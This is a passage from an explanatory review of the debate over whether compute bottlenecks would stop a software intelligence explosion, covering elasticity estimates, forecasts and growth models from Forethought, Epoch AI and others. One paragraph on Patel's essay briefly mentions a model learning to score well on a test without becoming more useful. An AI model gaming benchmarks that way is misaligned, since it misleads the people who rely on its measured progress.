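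Forethought thinks the second explanation is more likely, because AI researchers can get by with less compute in ways that have no equivalent in a factory. They can test an idea on a smaller model, or stop an experiment early once the result is clear. But compute could also be harder to replace than factory machines. A factory short of machines can often do a job by hand, whereas thinking may be a poor substitute for a large training run if nobody can predict what happens at that scale.

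The borrowed figure is also hard to square with the growth of compute in AI, which has been much faster than the growth of talent for years. If the elasticity were as low as 0.7, talent should by now be the scarcer input and extra chips should be worth less and less, yet researchers still complain of a shortage of chips. Defenders of a low elasticity can answer that the input that matters is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has grown little because the largest training runs have grown too.

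These objections make the factory figure a poor basis for a forecast, but the argument from experiments does not depend on it. Forethought thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which would delay the bottleneck but not necessarily remove it. Although it criticizes the manufacturing comparison, it puts the chance of a takeoff at only 10–40%. It defines a takeoff as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) within a year and without more hardware. Later in 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* provided the direct estimate that Epoch AI had lacked, but its two versions put the elasticity of substitution on opposite sides of 1, which left the question open.

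Erdil left Epoch AI with a colleague, Tamay Besiroglu, to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. In the podcast interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), both still considered an intelligence explosion implausible, but they expected AI to eventually double the size of the economy every year or two. It is unclear whether they or Barnett have changed their minds in 2026. Their 2025 position shows that one can expect software-only progress to stall and still expect AI to transform the economy through automation across many industries and a growing supply of chips.

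### A stall without a ceiling

Progress can also stall if the elasticity is exactly 1, so that enough talent could in principle achieve any speed. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* illustrates this with the Cobb-Douglas function and a weight of about ⅔ on compute. It uses yearly growth rates of 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for talent and 1.1 for algorithmic efficiency. These are on a logarithmic scale, where 1.1 means roughly a threefold rise. Research inputs as a whole then grew by:

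⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85 = 1.15

Dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency (1.1) by this figure (1.15) gives returns to research effort of about 0.96. This is close to the threshold of 1 for a takeoff, but it describes years in which talent and compute both grew. When compute is fixed, only talent's third of the total contributes, so the effective returns fall to about 0.32 and each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last.

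A takeoff would require a much smaller weight on compute. With equal weights, the effective returns are still only about 0.5, and at these growth rates they exceed 1 only if compute's weight is below about 16%. The result depends much more on the speed of past progress. If algorithmic efficiency has been rising tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, the effective returns are about 0.67 with a weight of ⅔ on compute and 1.07 with equal weights. A stall is therefore more likely under the slower estimate of past progress, but the calculation could go either way under the faster one.

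### Whether an AI researcher is worth its chips

AI researchers run on chips that could otherwise run experiments, and Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* (2025) argues that this makes them a poor use of compute at first. Its very rough guess is that AI companies use 60% of their compute to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments. If experiments are already the bottleneck, an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than those of the best human researcher adds to the ideas waiting to be tested and takes away chips needed to test them. The company should therefore run "zero copies" until the AI has better ideas than its human researchers do.

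As evidence of the bottleneck, Inference Magazine quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who guessed that the programme would be perhaps five times faster with ten times the compute. This implies that 1% more compute speeds up progress by about 0.7% on average, which is close to the weight of ⅔ above. But the guess doesn't show how much extra talent could speed up progress, because two different functions fit it equally well. A Cobb-Douglas function with a weight of 0.7 on compute sets no limit on the gains from adding talent, while a CES function with ρ = −0.4 and a weight of 0.79 limits progress to 1.8 times today's pace, however much talent is added.

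The advice to run zero copies is too strong, because AI researchers need little compute by the standards of an AI company. Chan and colleagues' token count implies that OpenAI's compute could support about twenty million of them. If experiments use 10% of that compute, 1% of the experimental share could run 20,000. For a company with 2,000 human researchers and a weight of ⅔ on compute, giving up 1% of its experiments slows progress by about 0.7%, and a 2% increase in talent, or 40 researchers, makes up for the loss. AI researchers as good as the human ones would still be worth running if they needed several hundred times the assumed compute. Running none makes sense only if extra talent already has almost no value, and in that case companies would hardly spend so much on salaries.

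Inference Magazine's argument about the queue of untested ideas is stronger. When there are more ideas than chips to test them, a new idea helps only if it displaces a worse one. Suppose a company can test 100 ideas and the pool of candidates grows from a thousand to a million. If nobody can tell good ideas from bad ones before testing them, the larger pool is no more useful than the smaller one. Even with perfect judgement, the average value of the 100 ideas tested would only roughly triple, assuming that value follows an exponential distribution, in which ideas become rarer the more valuable they are. AI would help more by improving the experiments or finding kinds of ideas that people would not have had. Inference Magazine expects the situation to change, perhaps soon, once AI systems are better than the best human researchers at predicting which experiments will work.

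### Naam's estimate of the feedback loop

By 2026, estimates could draw on data from inside AI companies. In September, the futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam estimated on the blog Noahpinion that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In a loop that only just sustains itself, each improvement leads to another of the same size. On the simplest reading of Naam's figure, an improvement of 10% would lead to a further 1–2%, and that to another 0.1–0.4%. The feedback would die out after a total gain of 11–12.5%.

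Naam reaches the estimate by looking for losses in the loop from better AI to more research and back to better AI. One loss comes from the need for human help. On research tasks at OpenAI that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded on their own 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, although benchmark results suggested they could do the same on tasks that take a person hours. A research project contains many such tasks in sequence. If twenty steps each succeed 86% of the time and nobody corrects the errors, all twenty succeed about 5% of the time.

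Another loss occurs between token use and experiments. Naam reports in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October 2026), which recaps the September argument, that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If a simple power law connected the two, its exponent would be about 0.1, and doubling the number of experiments would take about a thousand times as many tokens. Finally, training a model for longer or giving it more time to think brings diminishing gains in capability. Together, these losses leave the loop well short of sustaining itself, though Naam calls the result a tentative calibration and expects to revise it.

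The figures on experiments are consistent with a queue for chips, but they have other explanations. Agents may have used most of the extra tokens to write and check code, or the experiments may have become larger. A count of experiments also leaves out how much researchers learned from each. Tokens are a poor measure of talent, since an agent can use many on a failed attempt. The ratio of 124 to 1.6 probably understates how well talent converts into progress.

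Naam's argument is more about diminishing returns in general than about compute. In the October article he argues that the loop can't sustain itself if research output grows only with the logarithm of the number of AI researchers and each doubling of software efficiency needs a fixed percentage more research than the last. Suppose a company's AI researchers produce 10 units of research a month, and every doubling of their number adds one unit. Each doubling of efficiency doubles their number, but the next doubling of efficiency needs 20% more research. After ten doublings, the researchers produce twice as much research a month, but the next doubling needs about six times as much research as the first did, so it takes about three times as long.

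The percentage increases always outgrow the additions eventually, but this may take a long time. If each doubling is only 5% harder than the last, progress speeds up slightly for about ten doublings, a thousandfold gain in efficiency, before it begins to slow. The argument therefore shows that growth can't accelerate forever, which few people dispute, but how much this matters in practice depends on numbers that are still uncertain.

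Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by pointing to friction, in the form of repetition and waste that increase as a company applies more agents and compute to a problem. More chips would clear the queue for experiments but would not eliminate this waste.

Naam made his estimate in September. One of his arguments, as Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) summarises them, was that there was no sign yet of faster progress. That argument became outdated in November, when the evaluation group METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI. But a speed-up does not establish a feedback loop that can sustain itself without more chips. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), sceptics replied that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even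 faster.

Naam remained sceptical after the report. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), he found that the length of research task that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than prominent forecasts had predicted. He relied on data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic had not published any in comparable detail. The best evidence for a weak loop therefore comes from different companies than the best evidence for a speed-up, and the loop may be stronger at Anthropic.

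## The view that abundant talent brings a sharp takeoff

People who expect a sharp takeoff agree with the sceptics that ideas get harder to find and that testing them takes chips, but they think a vast research staff could achieve more with the chips a company already has. They expect such a staff to find ways around a shortage of compute, at least for long enough to produce AI systems far more capable than today's.

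### A loop that needs no new chips

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the case in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025). They imagine that AI systems can do every part of AI research and that the supply of chips then stops growing. In their toy model, the chips can at first run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers make AI researchers twice as efficient, so the same chips can then run two.

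Progress speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the next two take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the model reaches infinity after eight months.

The toy model leaves out experiments, but Eth and Davidson allow for them when they turn to real data. They first estimate the returns to research effort, r, at about 1 to 4, then lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because compute was growing during the period their data cover. More compute let researchers run more experiments, and each increase in scale made new easy improvements possible. With a fixed set of chips, both advantages would disappear.

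Progress would stall at the low end of this range and take off at the high end. If the first doubling takes a month, the next two take two months and four months when r is 0.5, but 21 days and 15 days when r is 2. Eth and Davidson still consider a takeoff "at least decently likely", partly because they expect AI systems to "find effective ways around hardware bottlenecks". Both signed the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, which finds "a coherent pathway" to a takeoff but calls the evidence on compute mixed.

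### What a vast research staff could do with the same chips

With millions of AI researchers, a company could give every small experiment the care it now saves for its largest runs. According to Forethought, some could look for bugs and design flaws before a run starts, or work out whether a different test would reveal more. Others could monitor the run and stop it as soon as the result was clear, then compare that result with everything the company had learned.

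Suppose bugs ruin a quarter of all runs, and every run could stop halfway without losing anything important. Fixing the bugs and stopping runs early would produce about 2.7 times as many results from the same chips. If AI researchers also rewrote the code that controls the chips and made every run twice as fast, the total would rise to about 5.3 times as many. These invented figures show how modest savings multiply, but the gains are limited because a company can eliminate wasted runs only once.

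Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expects AI systems to become good at finding bugs. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he explains that a company can plant a subtle bug in a training program and reward a model for spotting it. Most such bugs show up in small runs, so this training needs little compute.

Greenblatt expects AI systems to struggle most with decisions about near-frontier experiments, because a company can run only a few, which gives models little practice. One solution is to make the company's main models smaller. They would perform somewhat worse at first, but researchers could train more of them and learn faster.

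Researchers could also switch to work that needs few large experiments. They could write better prompts, fine-tune existing models or improve the scaffolding, which is the software around a model that lets it use tools or divide up a task. In an analysis cited by Forethought, a single improvement of this kind often helped as much in a particular domain as using five times the training compute, and occasionally as much as using a hundred times. Eth and Davidson suggest that AI researchers might also abandon machine learning and design AI systems explicitly, which would remove the need for training. That is much more speculative, since researchers spent decades trying to build AI that way with limited success.

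### Whether a low ceiling is believable

In Forethought's April 2025 reply to Epoch AI's comparison with manufacturing, Davidson questions the ceilings that economists' estimates imply, which range from 2 to 100 times today's pace. Davidson calls a ceiling below 10 times implausible and doubts any below 30 times.

If talent and compute have equal weights, a ceiling of at least 10 requires ρ to be above about −0.3, and a ceiling of at least 30 requires it to be above about −0.2. If compute has a weight of ⅔, these minimums rise to about −0.18 and −0.12. For ceilings this high, ρ would have to be higher in AI research than most estimates for other industries.

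The argument rests on Davidson's judgement of what the ceiling could be, which comes from conversations with AI researchers and from thinking through improvements like those above. Chan and colleagues offer some indirect support by arguing that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were only a tenth as many researchers as today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. Given that, it seems odd that adding talent would help so little.

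In a CES function, losing talent can slow progress a lot even if adding talent speeds it up only to a limited extent. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, a tenfold loss of talent makes progress about four times slower, while unlimited talent makes it only 5.7 times faster. It would not be a strange coincidence for companies to be at the point where the gains from more talent start to run out, because a company that spends its money well hires researchers until the next one is worth no more than the chips the same money could buy. This argument is weaker for the speed and quality of thought, because no company can hire people who think ten times as fast.

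A sceptic can also accept a low ceiling on the pace of progress, which Davidson considers a viable reply. Intuition can't settle where the ceiling is, since the five AI researchers Forethought interviewed gave guesses ranging from 2 to 20 times today's pace.

Even if Davidson is right about the ceiling, progress may not take off. In the earlier example with a ceiling of 32, progress stopped accelerating once talent had grown 7.6-fold, long before its speed neared that ceiling. Davidson expects the bottleneck to matter only after talent has grown by several factors of ten. Davidson's argument is good evidence against a limit of five times today's pace, but weaker evidence that progress would keep accelerating.

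### One open route may be enough

Davidson also objects to the CES function itself. When ρ is negative, the function assumes that the scarcer input limits progress, however abundant the other is. Davidson thinks there may instead be several alternative routes to progress. AI researchers could learn from small experiments, design better large ones, improve scaffolding or have models generate their own training data, and "you just need one of them to work". A shortage of compute would then prevent a takeoff only if it blocked every route.

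Having several routes around the bottleneck helps less if they fail for the same reason. Suppose there are four routes, each with a 25% chance of working. If their chances are independent, there is a 68% chance that at least one works. If all four depend on large training runs and so succeed or fail together, that chance stays at 25%.

There is some evidence of a shared dependence on compute. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations looked good in small tests but not in large ones. Scaffolding needs less compute, but even a hundredfold gain would be only two of the five tenfold gains in Davidson's definition of a takeoff, and it would apply only to some kinds of tasks.

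Better data may be the most promising route. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Patel reports in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, than model design did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better synthetic data, which machine learning researchers can produce without experts from other fields. AIs could presumably do the same work.

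But synthetic data works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and coding, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. A 2026 Forethought article on data adds that companies now improve their data partly by collecting the work of human experts, but once AI surpasses those experts, it will have to create better examples than any that exist. That means thinking for longer, which uses scarce compute. Forethought expects this to make every step of a takeoff take longer than it otherwise would, but still expects each step to be shorter than the one before.

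The same article concedes that part of past progress came from algorithms that help more in larger training runs. If algorithmic progress would have been half as fast without growing compute, the estimate of r should be halved too (from 1.5 to 0.75, for example), and this "could very plausibly block" a takeoff. This is the most serious problem for the many-routes argument, because it affects the value of new ideas even when researchers can find them without large experiments.

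### What thirteen years of uneven growth imply

One objection to strong complementarity is that compute has grown much faster than talent. Greenblatt estimated the difference in 2025. Since 2012, when the image-recognition model AlexNet set off the deep learning boom, the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude, or 100 million times. The labour devoted to frontier research had grown by only three or perhaps four orders of magnitude, and by less after adjusting for quality and for the losses from working in parallel.

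The CES function shows how large the mismatch is. Suppose talent and compute mattered equally in 2012, talent has since grown about 3,000-fold, and ρ is −0.4. Doubling experimental compute today would then speed up progress by about 1%, which is hard to believe because AI companies spend more on research compute than on researchers. If the two inputs matter equally today instead, doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by only about 1%, which is also hard to believe. With ρ = −0.2, both figures rise to about 8%, so the history is much easier to reconcile with weak complementarity. Davidson found the argument fairly compelling and became more confident that ρ is above −0.2.

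Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replied that relative prices had also changed by many orders of magnitude. Compute became far cheaper while wages rose. A company will then buy more compute per researcher at any elasticity of substitution above zero, so one can't estimate the elasticity from the change in this ratio without comparing it with the change in relative prices.

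By Greenblatt's figures, compute per researcher rose about 30,000-fold. If prices alone caused this, the price of compute relative to wages must have fallen about 180-fold for an elasticity of 2, about 30,000-fold for an elasticity of 1, and almost 3 million-fold for the manufacturing estimate of 0.7. Whitfill is right about the method, but the reply supports a low elasticity only if the relative price fell enormously. When Whitfill and Wu used total experimental compute in their own estimate, they found that talent and compute were substitutes, which is consistent with Greenblatt's view.

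Their other version, which found that talent and compute are complements, counts near-frontier experiments. Greenblatt's argument is much weaker against this version, because the number of these experiments a company can run has hardly grown. Davidson guessed that talent, after similar adjustments, had grown perhaps tenfold over the decade. If the two inputs started out equally important and ρ is −0.4, a further 1% rise in talent would still speed up progress by about 0.28%. Researchers would be short of experiments but still well worth hiring, which roughly matches how AI companies behave.

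Davidson answers in Forethought's April article that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute. If these experiments limited progress, algorithms should have improved more slowly, but they didn't. However, talent grew over the same period and may have made up for the drop in experiments. Given this history, total compute seems unlikely to be a hard bottleneck, but near-frontier experiments might still be one.

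### Why AI research suits persistent search

Patel long doubted that AI research would take off, but changed his mind over about three months in 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says the main reason was mathematics, where AI systems had gone from high-school problems to a Millennium Prize problem, which they solved in 88 hours. They made this progress mostly through persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields, with little sign of the deeper creativity that opens up new areas of mathematics.

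Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, and solving a long list of problems is only a means to that. "But in AI research, the priorities are exactly reversed," Patel writes. A company wants a change that makes training cheaper or a model smarter, and can use it without knowing why it works. Machine learning also gives clearer feedback. Greenblatt points out on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a researcher trying to train a model twice as fast can see when they are halfway there, whereas a mathematician often can't tell how close they are to a proof. Most improvements in machine learning can also be combined.

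One objection is that someone must first find a measure worth improving. A model can learn to score well on a test without becoming more useful, and Cindy Wu, a critic of the essay, wrote that defining good measures was most of the work. Patel replied that good measures exist. Progress would be hard to fake across tests as varied as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity.

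The comparison with mathematics is weaker on compute. Checking a proof by computer takes little compute, so AI systems can try a huge number of proofs. But testing a new training method means training a model, and the model has to be large if small models don't predict how large ones behave. In that case, better search would produce more candidate methods than the company could test, and the methods would have to wait for compute, as the sceptics argue.

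Patel and Greenblatt discussed the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. These models arrived only once companies had far more compute than in 2020. Patel asked why, if research depends so heavily on intelligence, the many people working on reasoning in 2022 hadn't succeeded sooner. Greenblatt replied that the method could probably have given interesting results in mathematics even on GPT-3. Bugs, the difficulty of choosing the right settings and easier opportunities elsewhere had held researchers back, he said. Plentiful compute helped them succeed despite such mistakes, but he argued that better researchers would have made fewer. If that is right, talent could have replaced some of the compute, though this hasn't been tested.

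### Stated probabilities

The numerical forecasts below all concern what happens once AI can do AI research, but they define a takeoff differently. In August 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the takeoff's likely size in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They measured it in years of AI progress at recent rates, counting gains from both compute and software.

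| Forecaster and date | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, early 2025 | Software alone raises effective compute at least 500-fold above trend | about 50% |
| Davidson, spring 2025 (Forethought) | Effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware | 10–40% |
| Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 (Forethought) | Software alone brings more than 3 years of AI progress in under a year | about 60% |
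| Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 (Forethought) | Software alone brings more than 10 years of AI progress in under a year | about 20% |
| Anson Ho, 2026 (Epoch AI) | Software improves 100,000-fold in a year | about 15% |
| Greenblatt, 2026 (Dwarkesh Podcast) | One year brings at least 4 or 5 years of AI progress | about 50% (his median) |

If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows three- to tenfold, a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute equals about three to four years of recent progress. Davidson's spring forecast and the 60% forecast in August therefore concern events of similar size. The August probability is higher, so Davidson seems to have become more confident, although that forecast came from a separate analysis with a co-author.

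Greenblatt also seems to have become more confident. The 500-fold gain in the 2025 forecast equaled about five years of algorithmic progress. In 2026 he said that five years of AI progress on fixed compute would require about eight years' worth of algorithmic progress, because better algorithms would have to make up for the lack of growth in compute. If efficiency normally rises 3.5-fold a year, his new median corresponds to a gain of roughly 3,000- to 20,000-fold.

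Forecasts of when AI will take over AI research are a separate matter. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. In the interview he expected full automation around 2030 or 2031. Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

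The two sides disagree less than their arguments suggest. Ho leans towards the view that compute bottlenecks are strong, yet his 15% estimate falls within Davidson's 10–40% range for a very similar event. Davidson wrote in 2025 that it was hard to know whether he and Epoch AI disagreed in their overall conclusions.

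## The view that progress speeds up for a while and then slows

Some forecasters think AI researchers will make progress several times faster for months or a few years before it slows down again. They give different reasons for the slowdown. Software may approach the limits of what the chips can do, AI may improve only some parts of the research process, or training may take time that no amount of talent can remove.

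### A simulated burst

Davidson and Houlden quantified such a burst in their 2025 simulation for Forethought, which produced the 60% and 20% forecasts in the table above. They call the result an intermediate view.

The simulation starts when AI takes over all the research at an AI company. Thirty AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace each researcher, as in Forethought's survey of five AI researchers. The company's compute then stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review. Davidson and Houlden measure software by its value to research, so one doubling of software is an improvement worth as much as running twice as many AI researchers. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months and that it accounts for half of AI progress, with growth in compute behind the other half.

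| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Number of times the pace doubles when parallel talent doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Surveys of AI researchers and a simple formula put the initial speed-up at 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements. Their r accounts for fixed compute, so progress accelerates whenever r is above 1.

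The room for improvement is the most speculative input. They assume that training the first AI system able to do all the research takes about 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, or 10,000 times as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. They guess that better data and learning methods could eventually make training 10,000 to 10 billion times as efficient as human learning. For comparison, the largest gain they found on record was about a hundredfold over three years.

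As software improves, r falls steadily and reaches zero at the limit. With the median inputs, it drops below 1 once software has used up a sixth of the room for improvement, so progress speeds up for only four or five months. The formulas give about four years of progress in the first year, a little over one in the second and about half a year in the third. If the supply of chips kept growing as usual, progress in the third year would be roughly as fast as in an ordinary year today.

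Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with randomly chosen inputs. In 41% of runs, at least three years of progress happened within four months, and in 12%, at least ten years did. Ten years of progress in one year requires that the limits on software be distant and that returns stay high until software gets close to them. They think thirty years of progress in one year would probably require a major change in how AI works.

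The model assumes the slowdown, since r has to fall to zero. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that returns could worsen much sooner, perhaps because large improvements need huge experiments, or could hold up until software is within a factor of ten of its limits. The simulation also sets the elasticity of substitution at exactly 1, so fixed compute puts no ceiling on the pace of progress. If talent and compute are complements, the burst would be smaller.

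### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others. They call the result a growth spurt, an acceleration that sustains itself for a time and then stops. Take the earlier example of a training process with two necessary parts, and write A₁ and A₂ for the efficiency of each. The compute costs of the two parts add up, so overall efficiency, A, follows:

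1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose each part uses 50 units of compute and AI can improve only the second. If AI makes that part ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55, and A rises 1.8-fold. If AI makes it a hundred times as efficient, the total falls to 50.5 units and A rises 1.98-fold, close to the limit of 2.

The feedback weakens long before that, because improving the second part, the work AI does best, raises A less and less. At first, a 1% improvement in the second part raises A by 0.5%. After the tenfold gain, the second part accounts for only 9% of the cost, so another 1% improvement raises A by 0.09%.

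The maximum size of a spurt depends on the share of the cost that AI can't reduce. If that share is half, efficiency can at most double, which is only four to eight months of ordinary algorithmic progress if efficiency normally rises three- to tenfold a year. If the share is 1%, efficiency could rise a hundredfold. AI may also learn to reduce the remaining costs, which would start another spurt.

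A spurt can also end because the part AI is improving has little room left to improve. For example, kernels, the low-level programs that carry out the arithmetic on a chip, can become at most twice as efficient if they already use half of the chip's theoretical capacity. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making trained models cheaper to run, and less with designing new architectures.

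While it is happening, a spurt might be hard to distinguish from the start of a takeoff. Ord shows that, without strong assumptions about the formula, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out unlimited growth.

### Faster AI research without faster progress elsewhere

Even a lasting acceleration in AI research might have limited effects outside it, because the feedback loop requires only what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. These help to improve algorithms, while broad capabilities matter for the rest of the economy.

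Algorithmic progress can speed up while progress in broad capabilities slows down. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles in five months, then in four, then in three. If the first doubling raises broad capabilities by 10%, the second by 5% and the third by 2.5%, the gain per month falls from about 2% to 1.25% to 0.8%.

Progress could speed up and then slow if AI improves fastest at work with quick, reliable tests, such as coding, mathematics and optimising algorithms. Other work may need data that are slow to collect. Ord adds that some measures of capability can become infinite without any dramatic change in the world. For instance, the average time between an AI system's mistakes becomes infinite when the system is 100% reliable on a set of tasks, but the system may still be poor at everything else.

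Some evidence suggests such a gap exists today. A November 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* tested six models on tasks from the organisation's own work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead its general index of capabilities. This doesn't show that the gap will widen, and a narrow acceleration could also close it. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI system that, while trying to improve its benchmark scores, discovers how to learn new skills from very few examples.

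### Delays that talent cannot remove

Adding researchers doesn't make a training run finish sooner. Chan and colleagues list time-intensive processes as a separate obstacle to an intelligence explosion, and consider training runs, which can take three months or more, the most significant of these. If every round of improvement required a three-month run, there could be at most four rounds a year. Some research also has to be done in sequence, which Epoch AI argues could delay a takeoff.

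Such delays would shape a burst by limiting how far Ord's generation time, the time one round of improvement takes, can fall. If each round doubles algorithmic efficiency and takes a year, efficiency doubles every year. If AI researchers cut the generation time to three months, efficiency rises 16-fold a year, and at one month it would rise about 4,000-fold. Growth accelerates while the generation time is falling, then continues at a constant rate once the generation time reaches its minimum. Ord expects progress to level off only later, as AI approaches some limit on its capabilities.

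Different kinds of improvement take very different amounts of time. An AI agent can redesign its own scaffolding in seconds, developing a better pre-training method takes months, and building a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Ord expects the fastest kinds of improvement to run out soon if the underlying model stays the same. A company could therefore go through thousands of rounds of scaffolding improvements and still have to wait for the next large training run.

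Chan and colleagues suggest two ways to shorten the wait. A company can keep improving an existing model through post-training, the further training that follows pre-training, or it can use better algorithms to train new models faster. If algorithmic efficiency rises ninefold, a training run that used to take three months could finish in one and still use three times as much effective compute as the old run. The company gets its next model sooner but gives up part of the gain in capability.

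Davidson and Houlden tested this trade-off in a version of their simulation. Whenever the pace of software progress doubled, the company had to spend one doubling of software on halving its training time. The chances of compressing three or ten years of progress into one year barely changed. But this version lets training time keep shrinking, so it doesn't test the effect of a minimum generation time, which Ord considers likely. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how strongly training time would hold back progress.

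### How long compute stays scarce

Fixed compute is a reasonable assumption for a burst that lasts a few months, but not for one that lasts several years. According to Epoch AI, the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, capacity rises by about half in four months and 36-fold in three years. Growth seems to have slowed. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that capacity had risen 2.6-fold in a year. Epoch AI also reports that quarterly additions of capacity were growing about sixfold in 2023 and are now growing about 2.5-fold a year.

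A company can use extra chips to run more AI researchers as well as more experiments, so more chips would not necessarily make compute less scarce relative to talent. But they would raise the maximum pace of research when compute is scarce. If total experimental compute limits research, 3.3 times as many chips allow about 3.3 times as much research effort. If near-frontier experiments are the limit, the gain could be close to zero.

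A leading company can escape the shortage for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but its compute can't grow faster than the total supply forever. OpenAI increased its share in 2025, when its compute grew fourfold and the world's stock, by Epoch AI's estimate, tripled. Anthropic's spending on compute is also growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

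The output of better AI can also pay for the chips that improve it further. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, explosive growth requires every dollar spent on running AI to ultimately return more than a dollar of output. The economy can then invest the surplus in more chips and research.

The column, by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek, summarises their own work. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which advances in one field of research make research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere are enough to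 make growth approach infinity within six years.

Loops that would fade on their own can therefore sustain each other. Cunningham and colleagues extend their test for acceleration to these loops, and the strengths must again add up to more than 1. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.7, and a 1% gain in capability also raises revenue by 0.8%. If spending that extra revenue on compute and data raises capability by another 0.4%, the total is 1.1, although neither loop reaches 1 alone. The real values are unknown, and Cunningham and colleagues count five more elasticities that researchers would have to estimate.

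In an earlier analysis, Forethought gave the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself once AI has automated AI research. It gave about 65% to the loop in which AI improves chip technology and about 80% to the loop in which AI helps produce more chips. But Chan and colleagues point out that hardware improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction that take years. The loops most likely to sustain acceleration are therefore also the slowest, so acceleration from software could fade and progress could speed up again years later as chip technology and production improve.

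Limits on power and capital could slow this recovery. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In June 2026 the same page projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, the companies would have to draw on savings or raise money from investors and lenders. AI companies already rely largely on outside investment, so whether better AI leads to more chips depends partly on investors' expectations.

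Local opposition is another obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Epoch AI warns that demand for compute to run AI models may soon outgrow supply and push up prices. Every chip a company reserved for experiments would then cost it more in lost sales.

### Too small to matter, or a takeoff in all but name

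Sceptics can object that the acceleration may be too small to matter. Erdil and Barnett expected it to end before software efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson and Houlden equate a tenfold rise in effective compute with one year of recent progress, so by Erdil and Barnett's estimate the acceleration would end after about a year's worth of gains. An acceleration that only doubled efficiency would add even less. In 43% of Davidson and Houlden's own runs, progress never reaches three years' worth in a single year.

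Even a moderate burst could matter if it comes just as AI systems are overtaking the best human experts, which is when Davidson and Houlden expect it. Three years of progress took AI from GPT-2, which could write passable paragraphs, to ChatGPT. Ord argues that making progress ten times as fast could be dangerous even without further acceleration, because society would have to cope with a decade of change every year.

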